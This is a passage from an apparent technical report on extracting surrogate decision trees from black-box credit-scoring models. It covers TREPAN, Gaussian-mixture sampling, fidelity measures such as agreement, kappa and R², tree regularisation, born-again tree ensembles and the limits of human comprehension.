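Each question in a tree divides the applicants, so even a large sample can leave few cases at the lower levels. After five questions, 1,000 applicants are spread over as many as 32 leaves, or about 31 per leaf, and a question based on 31 cases may reflect chance as much as the network's behavior. For an ordinary credit tree, the only remedy is more borrowers with known outcomes. A surrogate tree's sample is easier to enlarge, because the network can label any applicant the analyst makes up.

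Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, turned this idea into an algorithm called TREPAN in the mid-1990s. Trepanning is the old practice of drilling a hole in the skull, though Craven adds that the name also stands for "trees parroting networks". The algorithm works like this:

1. The network labels its own training cases, and the tree begins as a single leaf.
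2. TREPAN takes the leaf where a further question could add the most fidelity.
3. It chooses a question from the cases at that leaf and makes a new leaf for each answer.
4. At each new leaf it counts the cases. If there are fewer than a set minimum, it generates extra applicants who would reach that leaf, and the network labels them.
5. If the network gives practically everyone at the leaf the same decision, the leaf is finished. Otherwise it joins the queue for step 2.
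6. The process ends when the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.

Craven and Shavlik set the minimum at 1,000 cases, and Craven's thesis raised it to 10,000. In the invented example, 100 applicants have both a missed payment and high debts, so TREPAN would generate 900 more at the lower setting. Each new case would also have a missed payment and high debts, and TREPAN would draw every other fact at random, at the frequencies in the training data. If 5% of the training cases have a credit history shorter than a year, about 5% of the generated cases will too.

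TREPAN ranks the leaves in step 2 by reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree and the network agree. The product is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf and on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that disagrees with the network on half of its cases but receives 2% of applicants scores 0.01, while a leaf that disagrees on 10% of its cases but receives 40% of applicants scores 0.04 and ranks higher. After the first question in the example, both leaves score 0.085 because each has 85 disagreements.

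Most tree algorithms use questions that test one condition at a time. TREPAN can also use m-of-n questions, which test whether an applicant meets at least m of n conditions. For instance, one question might test whether an applicant meets at least two of three conditions: a missed payment, debts above 35% of income, and income below £20,000. A tree of single-condition questions needs five to express the same rule. To build an m-of-n question, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It keeps the two best candidates at each stage and accepts a longer question only if it divides the cases in a significantly different way.

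Craven tested m-of-n questions by running TREPAN with and without them on six problems, ranging from heart disease to telephone faults. On most of these problems, trees with m-of-n questions matched the network better than trees with the same number of ordinary questions. On one DNA problem, a tree with a single m-of-n question beat much larger trees of ordinary ones. Craven acknowledges that comparing trees by number of questions somewhat favours m-of-n trees, because a question with several conditions takes more reading than a single question about income.

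In step 5, TREPAN treats a leaf as finished only after a long run of identical labels. Craven's formula for the length of the run is z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the share of exceptions the analyst will tolerate and z is the value from the normal distribution for the analyst's chosen confidence level. For 95% confidence that no more than 5% of cases are exceptions, z is 1.645 and the formula gives a run of 52 cases.

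The analyst chooses the size limit. Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 questions, enough to fill a tree four levels deep, and the thesis allowed 31. The thesis version also sets aside a tenth of the training data. TREPAN produces a series of trees as it adds questions, and this version returns the one that best matches the network on the set-aside cases. Finally, TREPAN removes any question whose answers all lead to the same decision. In the invented tree, this would remove both debt questions and leave the one about missed payments.

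TREPAN grows the most promising leaf first. Craven found that this made hardly any difference to fidelity compared with growing the tree a whole level at a time, but it does make the tree's size easier to control. TREPAN can stop at nine questions, whereas level-by-level growth jumps from three to seven to fifteen.

Craven and Shavlik's original tests did not include lending. The nearest early use in finance was on a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports that a TREPAN tree was as accurate as that network, but equal accuracy does not show how closely the tree's predictions matched the network's.

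### Drawing applicants from a fitted distribution

TREPAN draws each fact about a generated applicant separately, so it ignores correlations between them, such as older people having longer credit histories. It partly corrects for this by recalculating the frequencies from the real cases that reach a leaf, if a statistical test finds that those frequencies differ enough from the wider population's. Within a leaf, however, it still draws each fact separately.

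In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) start by fitting a distribution to all the facts together. They use a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the population as several clusters, each with its own bell curve for every fact. One cluster might contain young renters with modest incomes and short credit histories, and another homeowners in their fifties with larger incomes and long histories. To generate an applicant, the algorithm picks a cluster and draws each fact from that cluster's curves. The facts are independent within a cluster, but because the clusters differ, older people in the generated population can still tend to have longer histories. Bastani, Bastani and Kim argue in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a longer account of the method, that with enough clusters the mixture can fit any well-behaved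 distribution.

The tree then grows much as TREPAN's does. At each leaf, the algorithm draws a fixed number of new applicants who meet every condition on the path to it (1,000 in the paper's medical example), and the network labels them. For each leaf, the algorithm finds the question that most reduces Gini impurity, weighted by the share of the population that reaches the leaf. It then splits the leaf with the largest weighted reduction. In the invented example, a debt question would reduce weighted impurity by 0.0179 among people without a missed payment and by 0.0163 among those with one. The algorithm would therefore split the group without missed payments first, although TREPAN ranks the two as equal.

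Bastani and colleagues cut the bell curves off at the path's thresholds and draw applicants only from what remains, so every applicant drawn reaches the leaf. An older method, born-again trees, generates applicants from the whole population and discards those who don't reach it. If 1% of people reach a leaf, the analyst has to generate 100,000 applicants to keep 1,000, and even fewer reach leaves deep in the tree.

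They also prove that as the number of generated cases at each leaf grows, the tree converges on the one that the same procedure would build with unlimited data, so chance in the sample stops affecting the choice of questions. This guarantee is useful but limited. The tree it converges on is the best that one-step-at-a-time growth can produce at that size, but it could still match the network badly. The guarantee also applies to the fitted population, which may differ from the people who apply for loans.

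### What made-up applicants add, and where they mislead

The main advantage of generated cases is that the network can label them quickly. It can label a million invented applicants in minutes, whereas a lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays. Craven estimated the benefit by running TREPAN on the same six problems without generated cases. The trees matched their networks clearly less well on three problems, and there was little difference on two. One of those two had 20,000 real examples, so leaves with few examples were less of a problem.

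Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm, which generates no new cases. Their trees were more faithful in all twelve comparisons, though often by a small margin. Among the tests that involved sorting cases into categories, the gap was widest for a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many trees) on a prostate cancer dataset of only 97 patients. Their trees scored 0.900 and CART's scored 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement.

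On the sixth of Craven's problems, however, TREPAN did considerably better without generated cases. The task was to diagnose faults in local telephone lines. Craven's explanation is that many facts about a line depend on one another, so drawing them separately produced misleading examples. Facts in a credit file also depend on one another, and generated cases have misled a tree on credit data too. Separate draws can easily produce a 22-year-old with 15 years of credit history. A mixture of Gaussians makes such cases rarer, but it may generate a negative income or 1.4 missed payments, because a bell curve has no lower limit and isn't restricted to whole numbers.

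The network will score even an applicant whose combination of features is impossible. Because it was not trained on such applicants, the score is close to arbitrary, and a small tree may use one of its few splits to reproduce it. Analysts can reduce the problem by writing rules that reject impossible combinations, or by using real but unlabelled people, such as previously rejected applicants, before generating synthetic ones.

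How closely the sampled cases should resemble real ones depends partly on what the reader wants from the tree. When Craven drew cases evenly across all possible values instead of imitating the real population, fidelity on real cases fell in three of the six problems, dramatically for the telephone lines. But Craven notes that drawing evenly is reasonable for someone who wants a tree that is equally faithful everywhere. A validator who wants to know how the network would treat very unusual applications might accept a worse match on typical ones.

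### Greedy trees and optimal trees

All the algorithms described so far are greedy, meaning they choose the best question available at each step and never revise it. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), another paper on the Bastani method, gives two reasons for growing trees greedily. The approach can handle large problems, and it puts the more relevant facts higher in the tree, which suits a reader who starts at the top.

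A greedy algorithm can also miss a simple solution. Imagine a network that refuses applicants whose loan form and bank records disagree. It turns down those who say they have a job but receive no salary payments, and those who say they have no job but do receive them. If each of the four possible groups has 250 applicants, the network refuses 500 out of 1,000. Splitting on either the form or the bank records leaves 250 refusals among 500 people on each side. Neither split lowers the impurity from 0.5, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing either, even though a tree that uses both reproduces the network perfectly.

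An exact method looks for the best tree of a given size by choosing all its questions together, but the number of possible trees is enormous. With 20 facts about each applicant and ten possible thresholds for each fact, 200 questions are available at every point. A tree three levels deep has seven questions, which can be chosen in 200⁷ ways, or about 13 million billion. A greedy algorithm evaluates only 1,400 questions to build a tree of that shape. Computer scientists showed in 1976 that finding the optimal tree is NP-complete, so no known method is sure to stay fast as the problem grows.

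Exact methods avoid most of that counting. Once the top question is fixed, the best left half of the tree doesn't depend on the right half, so a computer can solve the two separately. This alone cuts the three-level search to about 32 million evaluations, although a fourth level multiplies the work by another 400. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) divides exact methods into two broad families. One, dynamic programming with branch-and-bound, stores the answers to smaller problems for reuse and abandons any partial tree that provably can't beat the best one found so far. The other writes the whole task as a set of equations with yes-or-no variables, such as whether a given question in the tree is about income, and gives it to a general-purpose solver. Better algorithms and hardware have made such solvers between a thousand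 and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

Even so, they struggle with large samples. Shikuri and Fujisawa wanted to divide a map into insurance zones that copied a black-box model's risk predictions. They found that the exact version of their problem became impractical as the number of data points grew, so they had to merge neighbouring points first.

The gain from an exact search is modest. Vidal and Ferry report that several studies found optimal trees a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on new data. Those studies measured accuracy, not fidelity, so they are only a rough guide to surrogates. Small trees gain the most, because a poor first choice is hard to repair with only three questions, and searching them exactly also takes the least computation. A hybrid method called SPLIT searches exactly for the top levels and grows the rest greedily, which gives nearly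 optimal trees in much less time.

Exact search is also hard to combine with TREPAN's best idea, which is to generate more data on reaching a leaf with too few examples. An exact method compares all possible trees on one fixed sample. The analyst can't know in advance which leaves will be short of data, so they would have to generate a very large sample at the start, which slows the search.

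## How closely can a small tree match the network?

In the example of 1,000 applicants, a tree with a single question agreed with the network on 830. A tree with no questions, which approves everyone, would already agree on 700, because the network approves 70% of applicants. A fidelity figure means little without a baseline like this. Researchers also measure fidelity in several ways, and these can rank the same two trees differently.

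### Three measures of fidelity

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the tree and the network make the same decision. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, define fidelity this way, using a test set. But agreement overstates how well a tree matches the network when one decision is much more common than the other. If the network refused only 5% of applicants, a tree that approved everyone would score 95%.

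Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if the tree and the network kept their own approval rates but chose applicants independently. In the example, both approve 70% of applicants and they agree on 83%, so C = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.83 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.60. A perfect match has a kappa of 1, and a match no better than chance has a kappa of 0. A tree that approves everyone has A = C = 0.70, so its kappa is 0.

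R² compares the tree's squared errors with those from guessing the network's average output for every applicant. It equals 1 − Σ(y − g)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the network's output for an applicant, g is the tree's output and ȳ is the network's average output. R² suits scores best, but it also works for decisions if the analyst counts a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and each leaf outputs its share of refusals. In the example, the average is 0.3, and guessing it for everyone gives squared errors that add up to 210. With the question about missed payments, the total falls to 135.6, so R² is 0.35. With the debt questions as well, it falls to 118.5, and R² rises to 0.44.

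| Tree | Agreement | Kappa | R² on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments only (two leaves) | 83% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Missed payments, then debts (four leaves) | 83% | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The debt questions don't change any of the tree's decisions, so agreement and kappa stay the same. R² rises because the larger tree separates people the network refuses 5% of the time from people it refuses 30% of the time.

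R² has no lower limit. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) points out that a negative value means the explanation does worse than a constant. A tree that gave every applicant a 0 would have squared errors totaling 300 and an R² of −0.43, but it would agree with 70% of the network's decisions.

The network's scores for the four applicants in the last section were default probabilities of 3%, 5%, 12% and 16%. A tree with two leaves cut the average squared error from 27.5 to 2.5, which gives an R² of 0.91 and a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points. But R² depends on how widely the network's outputs are spread. If the outputs for another group of applicants had a variance of 4 instead of 27.5, errors of the same size would give an R² of only 0.375. A lender that tests the tree on many very weak and very strong applicants will therefore report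 a higher R² than one that tests it on people near the cut-off, where a small error is most likely to change the decision.

All three measures are averages, so they can't show whether the mismatches are concentrated in one group of applicants.

### Why eight leaves can't capture a simple sum

Suppose a network's score is the sum of ten features of the applicant, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. This score is easy to understand, and a scorecard with ten lines could reproduce it exactly, but it is very hard to copy with a decision tree.

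A quantity spread evenly over a range of width w has a variance of w²/12, and the ten facts together have a variance of 10/12. A tree that cuts each fact into m equal parts needs m¹⁰ leaves, one for each combination of parts. Within a leaf, each fact varies over a range of width 1/m, so the score has a variance of 10/(12m²). The unexplained share of the variance is therefore 1/m², and R² = 1 − 1/m².

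| Parts per fact | Leaves | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 75% |
| 3 | 59,049 | 89% |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 94% |

An eight-leaf tree can split only three of the facts in half. Each split removes three quarters of that fact's variance, or 7.5% of the total, so the tree's R² is 22.5%.

Arranging the leaves differently wouldn't help much. Each leaf is a ten-dimensional box, and for a given volume the score varies least inside a box with equal sides, so a tree with N leaves can't have an R² above 1 − N^(−1/5). This limit is 34% for eight leaves, and reaching 90% takes at least 100,000 leaves. The tree in the first row of the table reaches the limit for 1,024 leaves, which is exactly 75%, so no tree of its size can do better.

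The ceiling applies only to trees that test one fact per question. TREPAN's m-of-n questions avoid it. If a tree asks how many of the ten facts are in the upper half of their range, there are eleven possible answers, and a leaf for each gives an R² of 75%, the same as 1,024 ordinary leaves. The count is enough because every fact has the same weight, so it doesn't matter which ones are high.

Decisions are easier to copy than scores, because the tree only has to put each applicant on the same side of the cut-off as the network. With the cut-off at the median score, the eight-leaf tree would agree with about 67% of the network's decisions, compared with 50% for approving everyone. This level of agreement is still poor for such a simple score.

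Credit data are usually easier to fit than this, for three reasons. First, the facts have unequal weights. Suppose one fact accounts for 60% of the variance in the score, another for 20% and the rest for little. A tree with eight leaves can cut the first fact into four parts and the second in half, which gives an R² of 15/16 × 60% + 3/4 × 20%, or about 71%. Second, the facts are correlated. In the extreme case where all ten facts rise and fall together, a tree could cut any one of them into eight parts and reach an R² of 98%. Third, many of the facts in a credit file have only a few possible values. For example, a single question captures whether an applicant has missed a payment in the past year.

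A different problem arises when a decision depends on two amounts together. Suppose a network refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and applicants' incomes are spread evenly up to £50,000 and their debts evenly up to £20,000. On a chart of debts against income, the boundary between approval and refusal is a slanted line. Each question in a tree can only split the chart horizontally or vertically, so the tree has to approximate the slope with a staircase. Four steps take eight leaves and give the wrong decision for about 6% of applicants. Eight steps take sixteen leaves and halve the error. But if the analyst adds the ratio of debt to income as an input, the tree needs only one question. A surrogate tree can use inputs that the network never received, and choosing them well may improve fidelity more than adding leaves would.

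### Tests on credit data

The best-known tests on real lending data are old. In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (2003), Baesens, Setiono, Mues and Vanthienen trained networks on three real credit data sets and applied three methods of extracting rules, including TREPAN. They concluded that the extracted rules could help a credit manager explain why the network had classed an applicant as good or bad. Lenders' models have grown much larger since then, so the study is better evidence that the method can work on credit data than of how closely a tree would match a modern model.

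In *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018) used the Spanish bank BBVA's records of 1,328 mortgages in Mexico, 1,025 of which were repaid. Each record held 19 facts about the application. The researchers trained a model on 80% of the loans, generated a million artificial applicants spread evenly across the whole range of possible values, labelled them with the model's decisions and fitted a tree to them. They did this for two models and repeated the copying 100 times.

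| Model | Accuracy of the model | Average accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on prepared variables | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Boosted trees on all 19 facts | 0.79 | 0.739 |

These figures measure accuracy and put only loose bounds on fidelity, the share of loans on which the copy and the boosted model agree. If the boosted model is right 79% of the time and its copy 73.9% of the time, the two could agree on as many as 95% of loans or as few as 53%. Since 77% of borrowers repaid, predicting that everyone will repay is 77% accurate. That matches the logistic regression, beats both trees, and is only two points below the boosted model.

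Unceta and colleagues argue that, with unlimited labelled cases and no noise in the labels, a large enough tree could copy a model without any loss, so they put no limit on the size of their trees. The trees still fell five or six points short. The researchers suggest this is because any real sample is finite and a space with many dimensions is hard to cover. For example, 19 facts at just three levels each give more than a billion combinations, so a million made-up applicants would miss nearly all of them.

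Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, show that a surrogate tree fitted to generated cases can match the network poorly on real ones. They trained a network to predict which of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan would default, from 23 facts about each. They then fitted a tree to 10,000 generated cases without using the real clients' data, as an outsider would have to. The tree's fidelity was 82.7% on the generated cases but only 25.3% on real clients.

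The tree first split clients by whether they had paid more than 373,000 in one past month. It always predicted no default for those who had, regardless of their record of late payments. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had paid that much, and 29,928 of the others reached a single leaf, which predicted default. A reader given only the tree and the 82.7% figure could not have known that almost all of the tree described clients who don't exist.

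This tree was unusually bad. Over ten attempts with the same sampling method, fidelity on real clients averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of nearly 18 points, so the result depends heavily on chance. Generating more than 10,000 cases didn't raise fidelity, because the extra cases came from the same wrong distribution.

Marton and colleagues propose an alternative, the I-Net, a second neural network that takes the first one's weights as input and outputs a tree. To train it, they generate many artificial data sets, train a small network on each, and adjust the I-Net until its trees match those networks on the data used to train them. Once trained, the I-Net needs only the weights of the network to be explained, not a sample of data. On the credit card data, its tree had a fidelity of 75.8% on real clients. The tree's main question was whether the client's latest payment was at least three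 months late, which makes good sense to a credit officer.

The I-Net's tree agreed with the network only about one percentage point more often than predicting no default for everyone would have. The bad tree predicted default for all but seven clients and agreed with the network 25.3% of the time, so the network must have predicted default for about a quarter of clients. Predicting no default for everyone would therefore have agreed with it about 75% of the time. Across eight data sets, mostly from banking and medicine, I-Net trees had an average fidelity of 86%, compared with 73% for the best of the three sampling methods, though sampling did better on two of the eight.

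Lenders usually have data that the outsider in this experiment lacks. A bank that built its own network has the training data. A bank that bought its network from a vendor still has records of its own past applicants, and can use them to fit the tree and check its fidelity. The experiment is a warning mainly for auditors, researchers and others who can query a model but have no data on real applicants.

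Marton and colleagues also tried soft decision trees, in which each question combines all the facts and gives a probability of going left or right. The I-Net's soft tree matched the credit card network on 83.3% of real clients, 7.5 percentage points more than its ordinary tree. But the soft tree is much harder to read, because each question involves 23 weights.

In recent work, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fit an ordinary tree to cases around one applicant, rewrite it as a small neural network with softened thresholds, and tune all the thresholds together to match the black box. They report consistently higher fidelity than LIME's usual surrogates on several public data sets. Each tree explains the model only near one applicant, so the results don't show how well a single small tree can describe a model over all applicants.

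### Training the network to be easy to copy

A developer can also change the network instead of the tree. Networks with almost the same accuracy can behave quite differently, and some are much easier to copy than others. So it may be possible to find one that is both accurate and easy to copy.

*Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) carries out this search during training. Training normally adjusts the network's weights to reduce its prediction errors, often with a penalty on large weights, known as L1 or L2 regularisation. Wu and colleagues instead penalise the size of the surrogate tree. At any point in training, they can fit a tree to the network's current decisions, prune it, and count how many questions it takes, on average, to bring a case to a leaf. The penalty is this average path length multiplied by a strength that the developer chooses. They call the technique tree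 regularisation.

Training works by estimating how a tiny change in each weight would affect the total. But a tiny change may leave the tree as it was or suddenly rearrange it, so the path length has no smooth slope to follow. A second, smaller network therefore learns to predict the path length from the weights. It trains on sets of weights from earlier stages of training and some random ones, each paired with its true path length. Its predictions change smoothly, so they can replace the real penalty.

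Wu and colleagues tested the technique on hospital patients with sepsis, patients with HIV and speech recordings. They measured the networks' accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For sepsis, at path lengths of 2 to 10 questions, networks with the tree penalty had AUCs 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks with L1 or L2 penalties whose trees were equally short. The networks with the tree penalty also beat decision trees trained directly on the outcomes. The surrogate trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases in the three applications.

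A sepsis specialist who looked at the trees thought one that predicted the need for ventilation was sensible. Another tree predicted high death rates for some young patients without organ failure, which led the team to suspect that the data lacked important variables.

The sepsis comparison is with networks that other penalties had made equally simple, but a lender would want to know how much accuracy it loses compared with its best unrestricted network. Two papers from the same research group give rather different impressions of this loss. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) reports networks that resemble compact trees "without significant compromises in accuracy". *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) warns that a strong penalty makes the network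 too simple, and that with a high enough one "fidelity will near 1 at the price of accuracy". On four public data sets, even a small increase in the tree penalty could quickly make the network give everyone the same answer. The two statements are compatible if a mild penalty reduces accuracy a little and a strong one reduces it a lot, so the developer has to find out where the losses begin.

The regional version uses several trees to try to avoid the strong penalty. Experts divide the cases into meaningful groups, such as surgical and medical patients, and each group has its own tree. The penalty falls mainly on the groups with the most complex trees, because penalizing total complexity tends to reduce the simple groups' trees to a trivial rule while the others stay complicated. These trees agreed with their networks on about 89% of cases on average. A lender could similarly use separate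 trees for first-time borrowers and existing customers. Each applicant would need only one short tree, but a validator would have to read them all.

Schaaf and colleagues aim for the same result with a simpler penalty that doesn't involve fitting trees during training. Its L1 part pushes most of the weights towards zero, so that each unit responds to only one or a few facts. A unit that responds to income alone draws a boundary at a fixed income, as a tree's question does, whereas a unit that mixes income and debts draws a slanted one. The orthogonal part pushes different units to respond to different facts, because otherwise the network might leave most of its information unused.

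The gains were largest where the plain network was hard to copy:

| Data set | Fidelity, plain network | Fidelity, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission of patients with diabetes | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Survival on the Titanic | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In each case Schaaf and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and, among those that matched the plain network's AUC, chose the one that gave the shortest tree. So the improvements in the table came with little or no loss of accuracy, but only because the researchers excluded the settings that reduced it. None of the data sets involved lending, and the networks were small, with at most a couple of hundred units.

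Schaaf and colleagues also tested stronger penalties. For the mushrooms, one setting produced a tree with a single question, about whether the mushroom smells, and an AUC of only 0.88. They considered this tree too simple to be informative. Strong penalties could also make the explanation less stable. They retrained the Titanic network ten times from different random starting weights and fitted a tree each time. With a mild penalty, all ten trees gave the same answer for every test case. With a strong one, fidelity rose from 0.91 to 0.98, but all ten trees agreed on only 70% of cases. A bank that retrained such a model every year might have to give its supervisor a noticeably different explanation each time, even if the data had changed little.

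The two techniques also differ in training time. Wu and colleagues found that the tree penalty less than doubled training time compared with an L2 penalty. Schaaf and colleagues found the tree penalty 30 to 70 times slower than their own method, and got satisfactory results from it on only three of their eight data sets. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the regional paper that the second network was very sensitive to its settings and that repeated runs often reached different solutions. A lender with little experience of the tree penalty should probably expect results closer to those of Schaaf and colleagues.

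Either penalty changes the lender's model, so the lender would have to validate the retrained network and show that it still predicts defaults well. A lender that buys its model from a vendor and has no way to retrain it can't use either penalty. If the penalty is so strong that the tree agrees with the network on every case, the lender might as well use the tree instead of the network.

### Turning many trees into one

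A random forest or boosted model already consists of trees, so it can be converted into a single tree that gives the same decision for every possible applicant. The only question is how large that tree has to be.

A single tree can reproduce an ensemble of small trees exactly because the ensemble uses a limited number of thresholds. Suppose the ensemble splits income only at £20,000 and £35,000, and debts only at £5,000 and £15,000. These thresholds divide applicants into nine cells, three income bands by three debt bands. Two applicants in the same cell get the same answer to every question in every tree, so the ensemble must give them the same decision. The single tree can therefore match the ensemble by finding an applicant's cell and returning that cell's decision. It can have far fewer leaves than cells, because neighbouring cells with the same decision can share a leaf.

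In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) study how to find the smallest such tree. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, as is even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble everywhere. With 17 facts and three thresholds for each, there are about 17 billion cells. Their algorithm applies dynamic programming, one of the exact methods described earlier, to blocks of cells. If every cell in a block has the same decision, the block needs only a leaf. Otherwise, the best tree for the block starts with one question that splits the block in two, followed by the best tree for each part.

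One of the six data sets was from FICO, the US credit scoring company, with 10,459 cases and 17 facts about each. The ensemble was a random forest of ten trees, each at most three questions deep.

| Model for the FICO data | Leaves (average) | Depth (average) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 47.3 over ten trees | 3 at most for each tree | 0.697 |
| Exact tree with the least depth | 71.3 | 8.6 | 0.697 |
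| Exact tree with the fewest leaves | 39.2 | 8.6 | 0.697 |
| Least-depth tree after pruning | 15.8 | 6.5 | 0.697 |

The exact tree with the fewest leaves has fewer leaves than the forest has in total, and the computer found it in less than a second. Vidal and colleagues then pruned it by removing every question that sent all the training cases the same way, which made it small enough to fit on a page. Such questions matter only for applicants unlike anyone in the data, and some concern impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. The pruned tree still matches the forest on all the training cases, but it is no longer guaranteed to match it for every conceivable applicant. On the FICO data, the two were equally accurate on new cases.

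The FICO result was among the best of the six. The exact trees with the least depth averaged 567 leaves, compared with 51 for the forests, and the one for a breast cancer data set had 2,279. Pruning cut the average to 33 leaves and barely changed accuracy, so most of an exact tree can consist of splits that affect hardly anyone. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), a follow-up, rebuilds the ensemble as a tree whose questions can combine several facts. This may shorten the tree, but it makes each question harder to read.

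A lender's own ensemble would be a much harder case than a forest of ten shallow trees. The exact algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of facts. Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster method that still guarantees an exact match but produces trees about 20% larger on average. It handled a data set with 50 facts and more than 130,000 cases in under a minute, though they don't claim the resulting tree was readable. In theory, the exact tree can be as deep as the depths of all the ensemble's trees added together. That limit is 1,500 questions for the boosted model described earlier, which has 500 trees with three questions on each path, but real cases usually stay well below it.

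An exact conversion also stays small only if the tree copies the ensemble's decisions rather than its scores. Cells can share a leaf when the ensemble approves everyone in them, but a boosted model that adds up 500 small numbers will give most cells slightly different probabilities. A tree that reproduced those probabilities exactly could merge very few cells and would be nearly as large as the full grid.

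A neural network has no list of thresholds to start from, and Vidal and colleagues say that it typically cannot be copied exactly. For example, the network that refuses anyone with debts above 40% of income has a slanted line as its boundary. A tree can only approximate that line with a staircase, and any finite number of steps will put some applicants on the wrong side.

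## How small must a tree be for people to follow it?

The single trees that copied random forests on the FICO data averaged between 16 and 71 leaves. A tree with 16 leaves fits on a page, but a loan officer may still struggle to use it. A tree can be small enough for finding one applicant's result but far too big for understanding everything it does.

### What to count

The depth of a tree is the number of questions on its longest path. A tree of depth five can have up to 32 leaves and 31 questions, but no applicant faces more than five of them. It can also have as few as six leaves, if at least one answer to each question ends the path. For example, the first question in such a tree might settle the result for 60% of applicants, the second for 20%, the third for 10%, the fourth for 5% and the fifth for the rest.

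| | Balanced tree | Lopsided tree |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 5 | 5 |
| Questions | 31 | 5 |
| Leaves | 32 | 6 |
| Average questions per applicant | 5 | 1.75 |

The last row is the average path length, which Wu and colleagues penalised when they trained networks to be easy to copy. It suits someone who handles applicants one at a time, because it gives common cases more weight than rare ones. For a validator who has to check every rule, the number of leaves is a better measure.

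The number of different facts a tree uses matters too. The balanced tree's 31 questions might all be about income, debts and missed payments, or they might involve 20 facts, each with a definition to learn. Questions about the same fact can sometimes be combined into one condition. If a path requires income to be below £50,000, then below £30,000, then above £20,000, the reader only has to remember "between £20,000 and £30,000".

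Repetition also makes trees harder to follow. Di Castro and Bertini (2019) point out in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* that when a fact appears at several levels, it is hard to see how the model uses it overall. Trees can also repeat whole branches, as the four-leaf tree for the 1,000 applicants did by testing for debts on both sides. Mues, Baesens and colleagues warn that this duplication can make a tree too large for the experts who have to validate it. One alternative is a decision diagram, which resembles a tree except that separate branches can rejoin.

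### Where the number seven comes from

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that people can understand at most about seven rules or nodes, citing Candelon and colleagues (2023). Taken literally, this gives two quite different limits. A node is any point in a tree, whether a question or a leaf. A tree with seven rules has seven leaves and 13 nodes, whereas a tree with seven nodes has four leaves.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* makes the claim in nearly the same words and credits it to cognitive load theory. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, describe that theory as dividing mental effort into three parts: the difficulty of the subject, its presentation, and the work of organising it in the mind. The theory is a good reason to draw trees clearly, but it doesn't specify how small they must be.

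The figure of seven is much older. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed two kinds of experiment. In the first, people had to identify a single stimulus from a known set. Listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch but often made mistakes with five or more. The limit was about six for pitch, five for loudness and four for the saltiness of water. In the second kind, people heard a list and repeated it. They could repeat about nine zeros and ones, but only about five unrelated short words.

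Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat these limits as aspects of one process, and suspected that the recurring sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) describes the seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argues that short-term memory holds only three to five chunks.

Neither experiment is much like reading a tree. A reader with the chart on the desk sees that an applicant's debts are 40% of income and compares this with the 35% in the question, without having to recognise a magnitude by ear or recite a list. Miller's review also contains evidence that people do well with simple two-way choices. Listeners could tell about 120 kinds of tone apart when the tones differed in eight respects and they made a two-way choice on each.

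Memory becomes a limit when someone has to describe the tree without looking at it, or compare leaves on opposite sides of a large chart. In these cases, a beginner may manage three to five rules. An experienced credit officer could probably manage more, because Miller found that people remember more by grouping items into familiar units. For example, an officer may think of "missed a payment and has high debts" as one type of borrower instead of two conditions.

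### What slows readers down

Piltaver and colleagues directly studied how people read decision trees. Their 69 respondents were data-mining researchers, other computing specialists and computing students in Slovenia and Croatia, and 52 answered all 98 questions. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, so that everyone knew the subject. Four of the study's tasks have close equivalents in lending.

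| Task | Equivalent for a credit tree | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the tree's result for one applicant | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
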